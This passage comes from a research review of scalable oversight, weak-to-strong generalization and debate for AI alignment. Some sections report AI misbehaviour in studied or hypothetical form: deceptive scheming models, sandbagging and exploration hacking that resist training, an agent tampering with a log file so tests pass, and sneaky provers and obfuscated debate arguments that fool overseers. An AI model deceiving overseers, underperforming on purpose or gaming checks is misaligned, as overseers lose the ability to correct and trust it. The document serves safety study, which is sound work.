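Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up identifies the method as EM posterior, which scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the higher-scoring methods would still work in the new setting.

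The researchers blame the student's initial preferences, which they measured only by asking for a single letter, A or B. On production data, the model barely preferred one response to the other. In the Bayesian example, a student that initially gives A a 52% probability instead of 70% can barely correct the supervisor. If a supervisor that is right 70% of the time picks B, the student's probability for A falls to 32%, compared with 30% if it had started at 50%. Letting the model reason before choosing might help, but the researchers didn't try it.

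A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), addressed some weaknesses of the April design. It had agents improve several safety benchmarks at once, so that overfitting to one of them would help less. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The test used a different kind of weak supervision, though, because the weaker model designed the training and got benchmark scores as feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that the April methods work at production scale.

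### How to test whether a combination adds anything

A combination can beat the baseline even if one of its parts does nothing. To find out what each part contributes, researchers need to train four students: one whose supervisor gets help, one with a change to its own training such as the confidence loss, one with both, and one with neither.

| | Plain finetuning | Generalization-aware training |
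|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted supervisor** | Neither | Student training only |
| **Assisted supervisor** | Assistance only | Both |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, or how far the combined gain differs from the sum of the separate gains:

interaction = both − assistance only − student training only + neither

The following numbers are invented. They assume that the supervisor scores 60% alone and 65% with assistance, and that the ceiling is 80%.

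| Invented outcome | Neither | Assistance only | Student training only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 66% | 70% | 71% | 75% | 0 |
| Redundant | 66% | 70% | 71% | 71% | −4 |
| Reinforcing | 66% | 70% | 71% | 78% | +3 |

In the additive case, assistance adds 4 points and student training adds 5, whether or not the other is present. In the redundant case, assistance corrects only mistakes that the student would not have learned anyway, so developers could skip it. In the reinforcing case, better labels make it safer for the student to rely on its own predictions, and the two methods together help more than separate tests would suggest.

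There are reasons to expect the methods' gains either to overlap or to reinforce each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all push a model towards answers that it finds jointly likely. If that is right, a debate between copies of the student may draw on much the same knowledge as a consistency-based training method, and their gains would overlap. But the confidence loss helped on BoolQ only with the more accurate of two supervisors, which hints that better supervision and the confidence loss reinforce each other.

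The experiment can mislead unless researchers follow some rules:

- **Use one scale for all four students.** Measured from the unassisted supervisor's 60%, assistance alone raises PGR from 0.30 to 0.50. Measured from the assisted supervisor's 65%, the same student's PGR is only 0.33, and most of the benefit of assistance disappears.
- **Report the assisted supervisor's accuracy.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether the student improved because its labels did.
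- **Give each condition the same compute.** If a debate costs ten times as much as a plain label, the unassisted condition should get an ensemble or more labels for the same money. Human time should count as well.
- **Tune each condition equally, without the test labels.** Any true labels used for training, stopping or choosing settings belong in the budget, and the final test should use tasks that played no part in development.
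- **Leave room below the ceiling.** If each method alone brings the student to 78%, the combination has only two points left to gain and will look redundant.
- **Repeat the runs.** With 2,000 test questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about one point. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is about two points if their errors are independent. A true interaction of three points would be easy to miss. Testing all four students on the same questions reduces the noise.

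The choice of scale also affects what counts as additive. Suppose each method halves the student's distance from a ceiling of 80%. Starting at 66%, either method alone gives 73% and both give 76.5%, for an interaction of −3.5 points. Each method works just as well when combined with the other, but they would count as partly redundant in the table. Researchers should therefore publish all four accuracies as well as the interaction.

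### Which of the four conditions have researchers tested?

| Study | Neither | Assistance only | Student training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, with the confidence loss | No |
| Lang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with debate | Yes, with the confidence loss | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes | Critic training comes closest | Yes, with the agents' methods | Not among the methods described |

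Sang and colleagues also compared assisted and unassisted supervisors, but trained the student on the labels in the usual way. Canavan and colleagues tested a combination of two methods that both work on the strong model, with no supervisor to assist.

Radhakrishnan asked for shared baselines in 2023, and Anthropic's public release of its code, datasets and baselines now provides some. Researchers could run the missing experiment by training a student on critique-assisted labels with one of the agents' methods. They would probably need a larger supervisor than Anthropic's, because if the supervisor can't follow a critique, the assistance will look useless however well the student learns from the labels.

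## Do the results hold if the strong model deceives its supervisors?

A strong model can give the same wrong answer for two different reasons. Suppose it reviews a program with a security flaw and reports that the program is safe. Weak labels may have taught it to predict what a human reviewer would say rather than use what it knows about the flaw, which is a failure of elicitation. Or the model may recognize the flaw, expect that nobody will check, and call the program safe because the flaw serves some aim of its own. This is deception, and a model that does this is scheming.

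Nearly all the experiments so far test elicitation. Burns and colleagues assumed that their models had no deceptive aims. A scheming student could get a perfect PGR by answering honestly whenever it recognized a test. The dishonest debaters in debate experiments are usually models that researchers told to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that a debater is lying only if it believes its claim is false. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* measures reward hacking, which a model can learn without a hidden aim, and leaves scheming and deception to future work.

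*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looks for deception within weak-to-strong training. The researchers gave the strong student a second objective that conflicted with the first, then sorted its failures by whether the student, its weak supervisor, or both could answer correctly. They define weak-to-strong deception as misbehaviour on questions that the student could answer and the supervisor could not. But a student could fit this definition without intending to deceive. Weak labels correct the student only where the supervisor is right, so a conflicting objective would probably cause most failures where the supervisor is wrong, even if the student had no information about which questions its supervisor could answer.

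### Two settings for testing a method

Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes his sandwiching test, with its held-back answers, only for models that aren't scheming. His adversarial test assumes that models scheme in whatever way most damages the method under test. A blue team submits a method, and a red team produces copies of the strong model that try to undermine it. The blue team then has to show that its method still works with those copies.

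To score the adversarial test, researchers need bad behaviour that they can recognize even when the overseers miss it. For example, the red team could train a coding model to delete a harmless dummy file. The researchers would then count how often the overseers approve code that deletes it.

Radhakrishnan thinks this test may be unfair to generalization methods. Some of these methods examine the model's internal activations, so the red team can't attack them unless the rules let it shape those activations. A real schemer probably couldn't do that, so allowing it would make the methods look weaker than they are. The test also assumes that developers know little about which behaviours training tends to produce, but weak-to-strong researchers are trying to find that out. He doesn't see how anyone could become confident that generalization methods work on scheming models, though he doesn't consider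 this fatal.

A commenter on Radhakrishnan's post is more pessimistic, expecting that some oversight methods can pass the adversarial test but no weak-to-strong method can. The commenter therefore prefers oversight when models misbehave only where they expect to get away with it. This seems right for methods that change only how the student learns from labels. The red team can build a model that answers every labelled question correctly and misbehaves on the rest, so training on those labels has nothing to correct. An oversight method might pass because the supervisor examines the bad behaviour itself. It still fails if the supervisor doesn't notice the problem, and passing shows only that this red team couldn't beat it.

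### The "leap of faith"

Leike dislikes taking a "leap of faith" on tasks nobody can evaluate, partly because a deceptive model could turn against its developers once it notices they have stopped checking. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he adds that developers might still be able to check a few answers at great expense.

The value of rare checks depends on whether the model can predict them. Suppose it deliberately gives one false answer in every 1,000. If it can't tell which answers people will check, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it can tell, it can give false answers only where no one will check, and more checks won't catch it. Developers can make checks harder to predict by choosing which answers to check after the model has given them, but this doesn't help with tasks for which no reliable check exists.

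Leike prefers to use a weak-to-strong reward model only to check a model trained with scalable oversight. If the reward model generalized badly, developers might miss a warning, but they wouldn't have trained the main model on bad rewards. If the main model is scheming, this check works only if the reward model is honest. Two models with the same pretrained base could share a goal as easily as they share mistakes, and both would be answering questions whose answers nobody can check. His broader set of consistency checks has the same weakness wherever one copy of a model checks another.

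### Would better elicitation prevent deception?

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk given after he moved to Anthropic, Leike (2024) claimed that solving elicitation would also solve a large part of deception, or at least help a lot. He called this a "bold claim", gave three arguments for it, and invited the audience to disagree.

One argument is that better elicitation improves the supervisors, since developers use models as reward models and as monitors of other models. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor using its full ability should catch an agent of similar size.

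This assumes the monitor tries to perform well. A scheming monitor might deliberately underperform, which Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, calls sandbagging. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, finetuned language models to resist reinforcement learning by underperforming on selected tasks. The models successfully resisted training meant to elicit their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while maintaining their performance on related tasks. The team also found that current frontier models, when they know enough about their training, can reason explicitly about holding back.

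Leike's conclusion therefore depends on what "solving elicitation" includes. If it includes getting full effort from a model that resists, the conclusion is plausible, but developers would already have overcome one of the main forms of deception. If it means a PGR close to 1 on models that don't resist, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The evidence Leike presented on detection is also mixed. OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs people had inserted into code. The critic missed far fewer of them, an improvement he estimated to be equivalent to using roughly 30 times as much pretraining compute. However, the test bugs were of the same kind as the training bugs. When people used the critic to judge model-written solutions, their accuracy rose on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

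In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to the one that worries people, in which a weaker model scores a scheming model's work. They found that the scheming model could subvert the task of generating ideas for machine learning experiments even though it was trained to maximize the weaker model's scores. Some prompts made the weak scorer much more robust, but the team doesn't know how a developer could find them efficiently.

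Leike also argues that a model putting all its ability into a task has none left for plotting. He concedes that it could wait, but says it would still have to use some capacity on every task to decide whether to act. I find this the weakest of the three arguments. Deciding might lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, or two more wrong answers on a test of 2,000, which nobody could distinguish from chance. A scheming model that wants people to trust it also has good reason to do its best on most tasks.

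The remaining argument is more convincing because it gives developers something to test. Developers who are good at eliciting abilities can train a model to deceive, see whether their defences catch it, and improve the defences if not. This is close to Radhakrishnan's red team.

OpenAI's "checkability training", which Leike described in the same talk, used a deceptive model in this way. One model learned to solve grade-school maths problems correctly and in a way that would convince a small verifier. Another learned to write convincing wrong solutions, while the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate as this training went on. When OpenAI instead trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Checkability training also left the honest model well short of the ability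 that the researchers thought they could have elicited.

The method needed known answers to create the deceptive model, and a model that researchers train to deceive may behave differently from one that develops its own aims. Defences can also be specific to certain flaws. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports an experiment with the word game Codenames in which scalable oversight fully made up for simulated flaws in the overseer, but used more compute. Each technique covered a different set of flaws, so developers would need to know how their own overseers fail.

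### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail when one debater is dishonest, even if the other is honest and does its best. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often make a long argument containing a few false steps that neither side could locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns prime numbers. A quick test can prove that a very large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors because it has none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. If the debate moves to ever smaller ranges, almost every range the judge checks contains no factor.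 With one false claim among 1,000, checking one at random exposes the error 0.1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics questions in their experiments were harder, because honest arguments about them were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees something complicated that one debater trusts and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere.

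Obfuscation is also a reason to combine debate with generalization. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between conclusions a model reaches through step-by-step reasoning and those it has learned by generalizing from many examples. Debate checks step-by-step arguments, but obfuscation limits it to arguments that are short or remain sound despite a few errors. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. Unless researchers find a kind of argument in which debaters reliably spot flaws, supervising those decisions requires the leap of faith Leike describes, trusting what the model has learned by generalizing.

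### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in its opponent's argument. One model, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
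3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply an error in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to split further, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is 20 percentage points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there is at most four points. Since her reward depends on the size of his errors, she earns very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can choose probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth.

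An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has five steps that must all be right, ρ is 5.

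With d levels of splitting, the theorem gives these average payoffs for Alice:

honest Alice: at least 1 / ρ^(d+1)

any Alice: at most (share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η

η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more compute. In principle, developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. But the payoffs can be very small. With ρ at 5 and three levels, an honest Alice is sure of only 1/625, or 0.0016, and an Alice who is right half the time gets at most 0.0008 plus η. The last round alone can pay up to 1, so training would have to pick up a faint signal among much larger rewards.

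The bound on Bob's compute grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, and with 1/η². The first factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Lowering η to 0.0008 makes the second about 1.6 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and real models might need far less. But the practical case for the protocol is strongest when ρ is much smaller than q, which isn't true of arguments in which every step must be right.

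If Alice's argument is correct but unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol then rejects a true answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects.

The honest Alice in the theorem must also know the answer to every subclaim. The theorem still doesn't cover anything the model knows only through pattern recognition and can't break down into such subclaims. And a proof that a good Bob exists doesn't show that training would find him. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of scalable oversight should centre on learning, because they need to explain how to train a model to compute the right answer as well as how to verify it.

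### A safety case that relies on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what developers would have to show before they could rely on debate. In a safety case, developers lay out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument has four main claims, and generalization matters more to some than to others.

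| Claim | Main evidence needed | What has to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to optimally. | A guarantee that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Nothing directly, since this is a question of elicitation |
| A model that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases. | A proof about the debate protocol, and accurate judges | The judges' accuracy, from questions people can check to questions they can't |
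| The error rate stays low in deployment. | Continued debates and retraining | The model's behaviour between one update and the next |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. | Limits on what the agent can do, and an analysis of possible attacks | Nothing if single errors do little damage |

The first claim contains a more careful version of Leike's. Buhl and colleagues argue that if the reward is mostly right, developers only have to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, rather than detect scheming, because an honest model would earn the most. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and the experiments by Jang and colleagues show that a model can deliberately earn less reward than it could.

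The second claim is most closely related to weak-to-strong training. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch has a model simulate their verdicts, much like the reward model in Leike's debate design. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't, and a scheming simulator might misrepresent human judgement on purpose. Developers can measure the judges' accuracy in mathematics, but that accuracy may not carry over to research questions with no known answer.

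The evidence is mixed on whether small models are good substitutes for human judges. In OpenAI's checkability training, solutions that a small verifier could check also became easier for people to check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and weaker models respond differently to debates. A developer would need to compare a small model's judgments with people's on the kind of debate it will judge.

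The third claim avoids most of the leap of faith because supervision continues throughout deployment. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers keep retraining the model on the results. The model can still misbehave wherever the debate fails to catch it.

The fourth claim depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a model that makes no errors in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same average. Developers would therefore need a limit on errors within each run as well as a low average. The sketch adds repeated debates about the finished paper. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the agent can coordinate across runs.

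They describe the overall argument as "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where developers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Many alignment safety cases instead justify a finished system just before deployment.

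The sketch also doesn't cover settings where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Retraining after such an action would be too late, so developers would need the model to behave well even in situations that didn't come up in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the model acts. They also hope that methods for finding situations where a model would misbehave could supply training data closer to real deployment.

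## Why do research groups favour different tests and combinations?

Research groups disagree about which failures to worry about most and which experiments to trust as substitutes for the one that would settle which combination works best. Nobody can run that experiment yet, because it would need a superhuman system and an answer key for work that no person can check.

### How can researchers measure progress without an answer key?

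In his 2024 talk, Leike reduced oversight to answering yes-or-no questions when nobody has the correct labels. One of his examples is whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task. He described four ways to tell whether a method is getting better at answering such questions.

| Test | What researchers do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Run the code or perform the experiment and see what happens | Many questions have no outcome to observe, or none that it is safe to wait for |
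| Sandwiching | Pay more expert people for better labels than the method had | Eventually nobody is expert enough |
| Inserted flaws ("tampers") | Damage an answer on purpose and see whether the overseer notices | The flaws may not resemble natural ones |
| Adversarial test | Train a model to add subtle, serious flaws or to subvert the oversight | A pass shows only that this particular model failed |

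Leike expects outcome checks and sandwiching to stop working as tasks get harder, so he is more excited about the other two. Suppose a model writes a program that splits a restaurant bill, and nobody knows whether it works. A researcher changes it to round every share down. The changed program is almost certainly worse, so the researcher can label the original as the better version. But that label doesn't show whether the original works. If the original also had a bug, an overseer could pass the test by choosing it and still have approved a faulty program.

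Test results also depend heavily on which flaws are used. Suppose a critic catches 90% of inserted bugs, but only half of natural bugs resemble them. If it catches 90% of that half and 30% of the rest, it will find 60% of the bugs in real use.

OpenAI's bug-finding critic did very well on inserted bugs but brought no clear benefit in an outcome check, where people judged model-written solutions whose correctness could be determined with test cases. The outcome check is much noisier, but it is closer to what developers need because it includes the person who has to decide whether to believe the critic.

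Leike cares most about automated alignment research, where he wants to rely on inserted flaws and adversarial tests, with outcome checks when available. He would start by having people judge the research, which he thinks is easier than doing it, and then add AI assistants and weak-to-strong generalization. At each stage he would measure how far the model still is from using its full ability.

These tests don't settle whether small models or people should act as the supervisor. Small models are cheap and fast, but Leike cautioned that using them to draw conclusions about people is "reasoning by analogy". He also said in the same talk, however, that one result had made him much keener on using them.

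### Does a small verifier predict what people can check?

That result comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the full account of OpenAI's checkability training. They wanted a model whose solutions are checkable: the verifier should accept the model's correct solutions (completeness), and no similar model should be able to get an incorrect solution accepted (soundness).

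The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The training data was grade-school maths problems with known answers. Each round had three steps and started with both models at their initial weights.

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
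2. The prover received problems with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should solve the problem, and a sneaky one should write a wrong solution that looks right.
3. The prover trained on a reward that combined the verifier's score with the solution's correctness. Its solutions then joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

The prover wrote several solutions to each problem. If v is a solution's score minus the average score in its batch, the reward was

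- v, if v is positive and the solution fits the prover's role
- −v, if v is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if v is zero or negative

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gives a helpful prover a reward of 0.8 and a sneaky one −0.8. Any solution that scores below average gives either prover −1, so both must first be convincing. An alternative reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the two provers developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

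The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle over time. In an early solution, it rambled about why someone might sell lemonade. In a later one, it divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concluded that the job needed four gallons instead of three.

In the human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those from the initial prover, which solved substantially fewer problems. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow.

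The method kept solutions readable while the prover improved, but it didn't make them easier to check than at the start. The researchers also left out problems that the prover always or never solved, about a third of the total in each round. The human test therefore lacks the hardest problems, which matter most for superhuman systems.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also fool people is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could explain the trend. The pilot also included provers trained only to raise the verifier's score. Repeated rounds of this training made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions, so making a small verifier more robust may not help human judges.

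The verifier's size also affected training. Training went similarly when the verifier used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable at one ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it never became more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Poor training settings could explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes. A person supervising a superhuman model could have both problems, because the model would be far more capable and would have read a great deal about how people think.

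The adversarial results also depended on effort. The larger verifiers, which had a hundredth of the prover's compute, withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Two of those attacks could still beat the smaller verifiers until the fifth round. Nobody knows whether the larger verifiers would have withstood a longer attack.

The study is good evidence that small models can help researchers test whether explanations are easy to check. A small verifier and a rushed person can both find an orderly solution easier to follow, even if they make different mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's mistakes matter too, because the student may copy them. The time limit also weakened the contractors artificially. A person with 45 seconds for an easy sum may fail differently from one with a month for a proof they can't understand.

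### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence on whether small models can stand in for human supervisors is indirect. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that models get wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that people and weaker models also respond differently to arguments. Neither study compared students trained on people's labels with students trained on a small model's labels for the same questions, so neither shows how much these differences would affect the student.

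However, Goel and colleagues cite image-recognition research by Geirhos and colleagues (2021) in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If language models follow the same trend, small models may become better substitutes for people. But the strong student would also become more like its human supervisors, which could make weak-to-strong training less effective.

Goel and colleagues' experiments compared models only with one another. The correlation between a student's similarity to its supervisor and its gain from weak labels was −0.85. Much of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, and after controlling for that gap the correlation was −0.35. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing that would require a way to make one model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

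Their results also suggest that the usual ceiling is too low. The averages below cover 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Usual ceiling (student trained on ground truth) | 86.3% |
| Higher ceiling (adding what only the supervisor knows) | 89.2% |

The supervisor was the smaller model, but it had trained on the task and started ahead of the student. The student recovered 3.3 points, which is 46% of the 7.1-point gap to the usual ceiling and 33% of the 10-point gap to the higher one. A student could reach the higher ceiling only by choosing the right model whenever the two disagreed.

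Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student got 71.9% of questions right, which fits the usual elicitation explanation. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student got 42.2%. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some are probably noise, since two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline questions. But if even some reflect knowledge from the supervisor, a small model that happens to know different facts makes an easier test than a person supervising a model that has read almost everything. People would still have something to add about what they want the model to do.

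Shared mistakes can mislead judges too. In another experiment, language models marked written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A debate or critique experiment that uses only one family of models could therefore make oversight look more reliable than it is.

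Using a judge from another company helps, but perhaps less each year as models become more accurate. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is the best argument for testing whether an overseer makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees, as well as how accurate it is.

### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

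Burns and colleagues worried that their student models' pretraining data already contained human-level answers to the test questions, or to very similar ones. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what pretraining contributes. They took 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from throughout the models' pretraining. They then trained each copy to judge which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor.

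The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 in the Pythia series, did no better than their supervisor. Later copies outperformed it, and then their scores levelled off and fluctuated. In these experiments, weak-to-strong generalization appeared only after enough pretraining.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why. Let d be the distance between the student's current rule and the true one. Close enough to the truth, training on weak labels satisfies

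pull towards the truth ≥ μd² − φd

μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in, and φ is the most that the supervisor's bias can pull it away. The right-hand side is positive as long as d is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 2 and φ is 0.5, the student is sure of a pull towards the truth until it is 0.25 away, after which the bias may win. But the inequality holds only near the truth. Pretraining can put the student in that region, whereas a random starting point almost never does in a problem with many dimensions.

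This doesn't show how much of the gain comes from leaked answers. Extra pretraining gives a model both better general concepts and more examples of people answering similar questions, so the two increase together across the saved copies. To separate their effects, researchers would have to remove the relevant answers from the pretraining data while keeping the amount of text the same.

Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a simple linear classifier could predict the right answer from the pretrained model's activations. On the harmlessness data, this explained about 90% of the variation between Pythia copies. This supports the elicitation theory less strongly than the figure suggests, because the student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, so part of the relationship was built in.

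Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because the image test by Burns and colleagues gave a PGR of around 50% without them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a student can beat its teacher through structural advantages such as greater width, though only under some conditions. Yao and colleagues accept that such routes exist but argue that pretraining matters most for language models.

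Anyone who expects future systems to learn mainly from human text can use the published PGRs as a rough guide. They are less informative about systems that acquire superhuman skills through reinforcement learning, because nobody has measured how much of the gain would remain without human examples.

### What does Anthropic put first?

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) collects problems that the company's alignment staff would like more people to work on. Anthropic says it is not a list of the company's own projects, so it shows what the staff consider important rather than what Anthropic itself works on.

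The document treats systematic errors that a model can exploit as the hardest case for oversight. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. In its notation, R is the overseer's score and R* is the true score. Suppose two answers have true scores of 0.8 and 0.3, but the second contains a mistake that people find appealing, so the overseer gives them 0.8 and 0.9. A model that can predict the overseer's error, R − R*, can get a higher score by giving the worse answer.

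Anthropic describes two responses to an imperfect score R. One is recursive oversight, which uses AI assistants trained on R to build a better score R′, then repeats the process. The other is to keep R and hope the model generalizes well, through either weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard training. Anthropic is "especially interested" in work that combines the two. This is the closest Anthropic comes in the document to preferring a combination, and it doesn't rank this one above recursive oversight or debate.

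Combining reliable labels on easy tasks with weak labels on hard ones makes good sense if the main worry is errors the model can exploit. Labels on hard tasks may reward the model for fooling people, while labels on easy tasks can be almost free of such errors. The easy labels could teach the model what a correct answer is, and the weak labels could show it which hard tasks to apply this to. Anthropic also suggests looking for a common structure in a model's honest answers, which could help even when the overseer can't judge whether the answers are right.

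The test in the *Recommendations* is performance against better labels that the student never sees. Anthropic's 2026 post on automated alignment researchers noted that people had discussed scalable oversight largely in theory, and that rapid progress might soon make it a practical matter. A PGR score lets researchers try hundreds of ideas quickly, but an idea can score well and still fail to help a production model, as in the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

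### What does Google DeepMind put first?

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team puts most of its effort into experiments on debate, which were still unpublished at the time. The team aims to let weak overseers give strong systems good incentives during training.

That aim explains the interest in debate. If a judge rewards the wrong behaviour thousands of times, whoever monitors the finished model has to catch all the consequences. Debate can improve the reward before this happens, and it lets developers keep a judge that is weak enough to trust. DeepMind's experiment on training against a debate judge addresses this concern better than a PGR on fixed labels, because it shows whether the judge stays accurate while the model learns to earn high rewards from it.

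The team has also tested human raters. When raters checked facts in AI output, evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their overall accuracy. Experiments with a small model as the judge might never have revealed this. The result is a reason to be cautious about designs that give raters as much AI help as possible.

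Another of the team's methods, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), doesn't require a better overseer. The overseer approves each step according to how useful they expect it to be, and the agent gets no credit for the reward a step brings later. Suppose a coding agent could alter a log file now so that a test passes three steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning may reward the alteration when the test passes. With MONA, the agent gains nothing from the alteration unless the overseer approves of it. However, the agent also gets no credit for good plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

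Shah and Farquhar say the wider safety team is in the "midgame" and now focuses more on getting methods into production. Much of that work concerns monitoring a model's written reasoning. They argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks, so the text should contain useful information about what it is doing. They are also preparing control methods in case future models reason in a form that people can't read. Their summary doesn't rank combinations of oversight methods or mention weak-to-strong generalization, but that doesn't mean they reject these approaches.

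### What about OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute?

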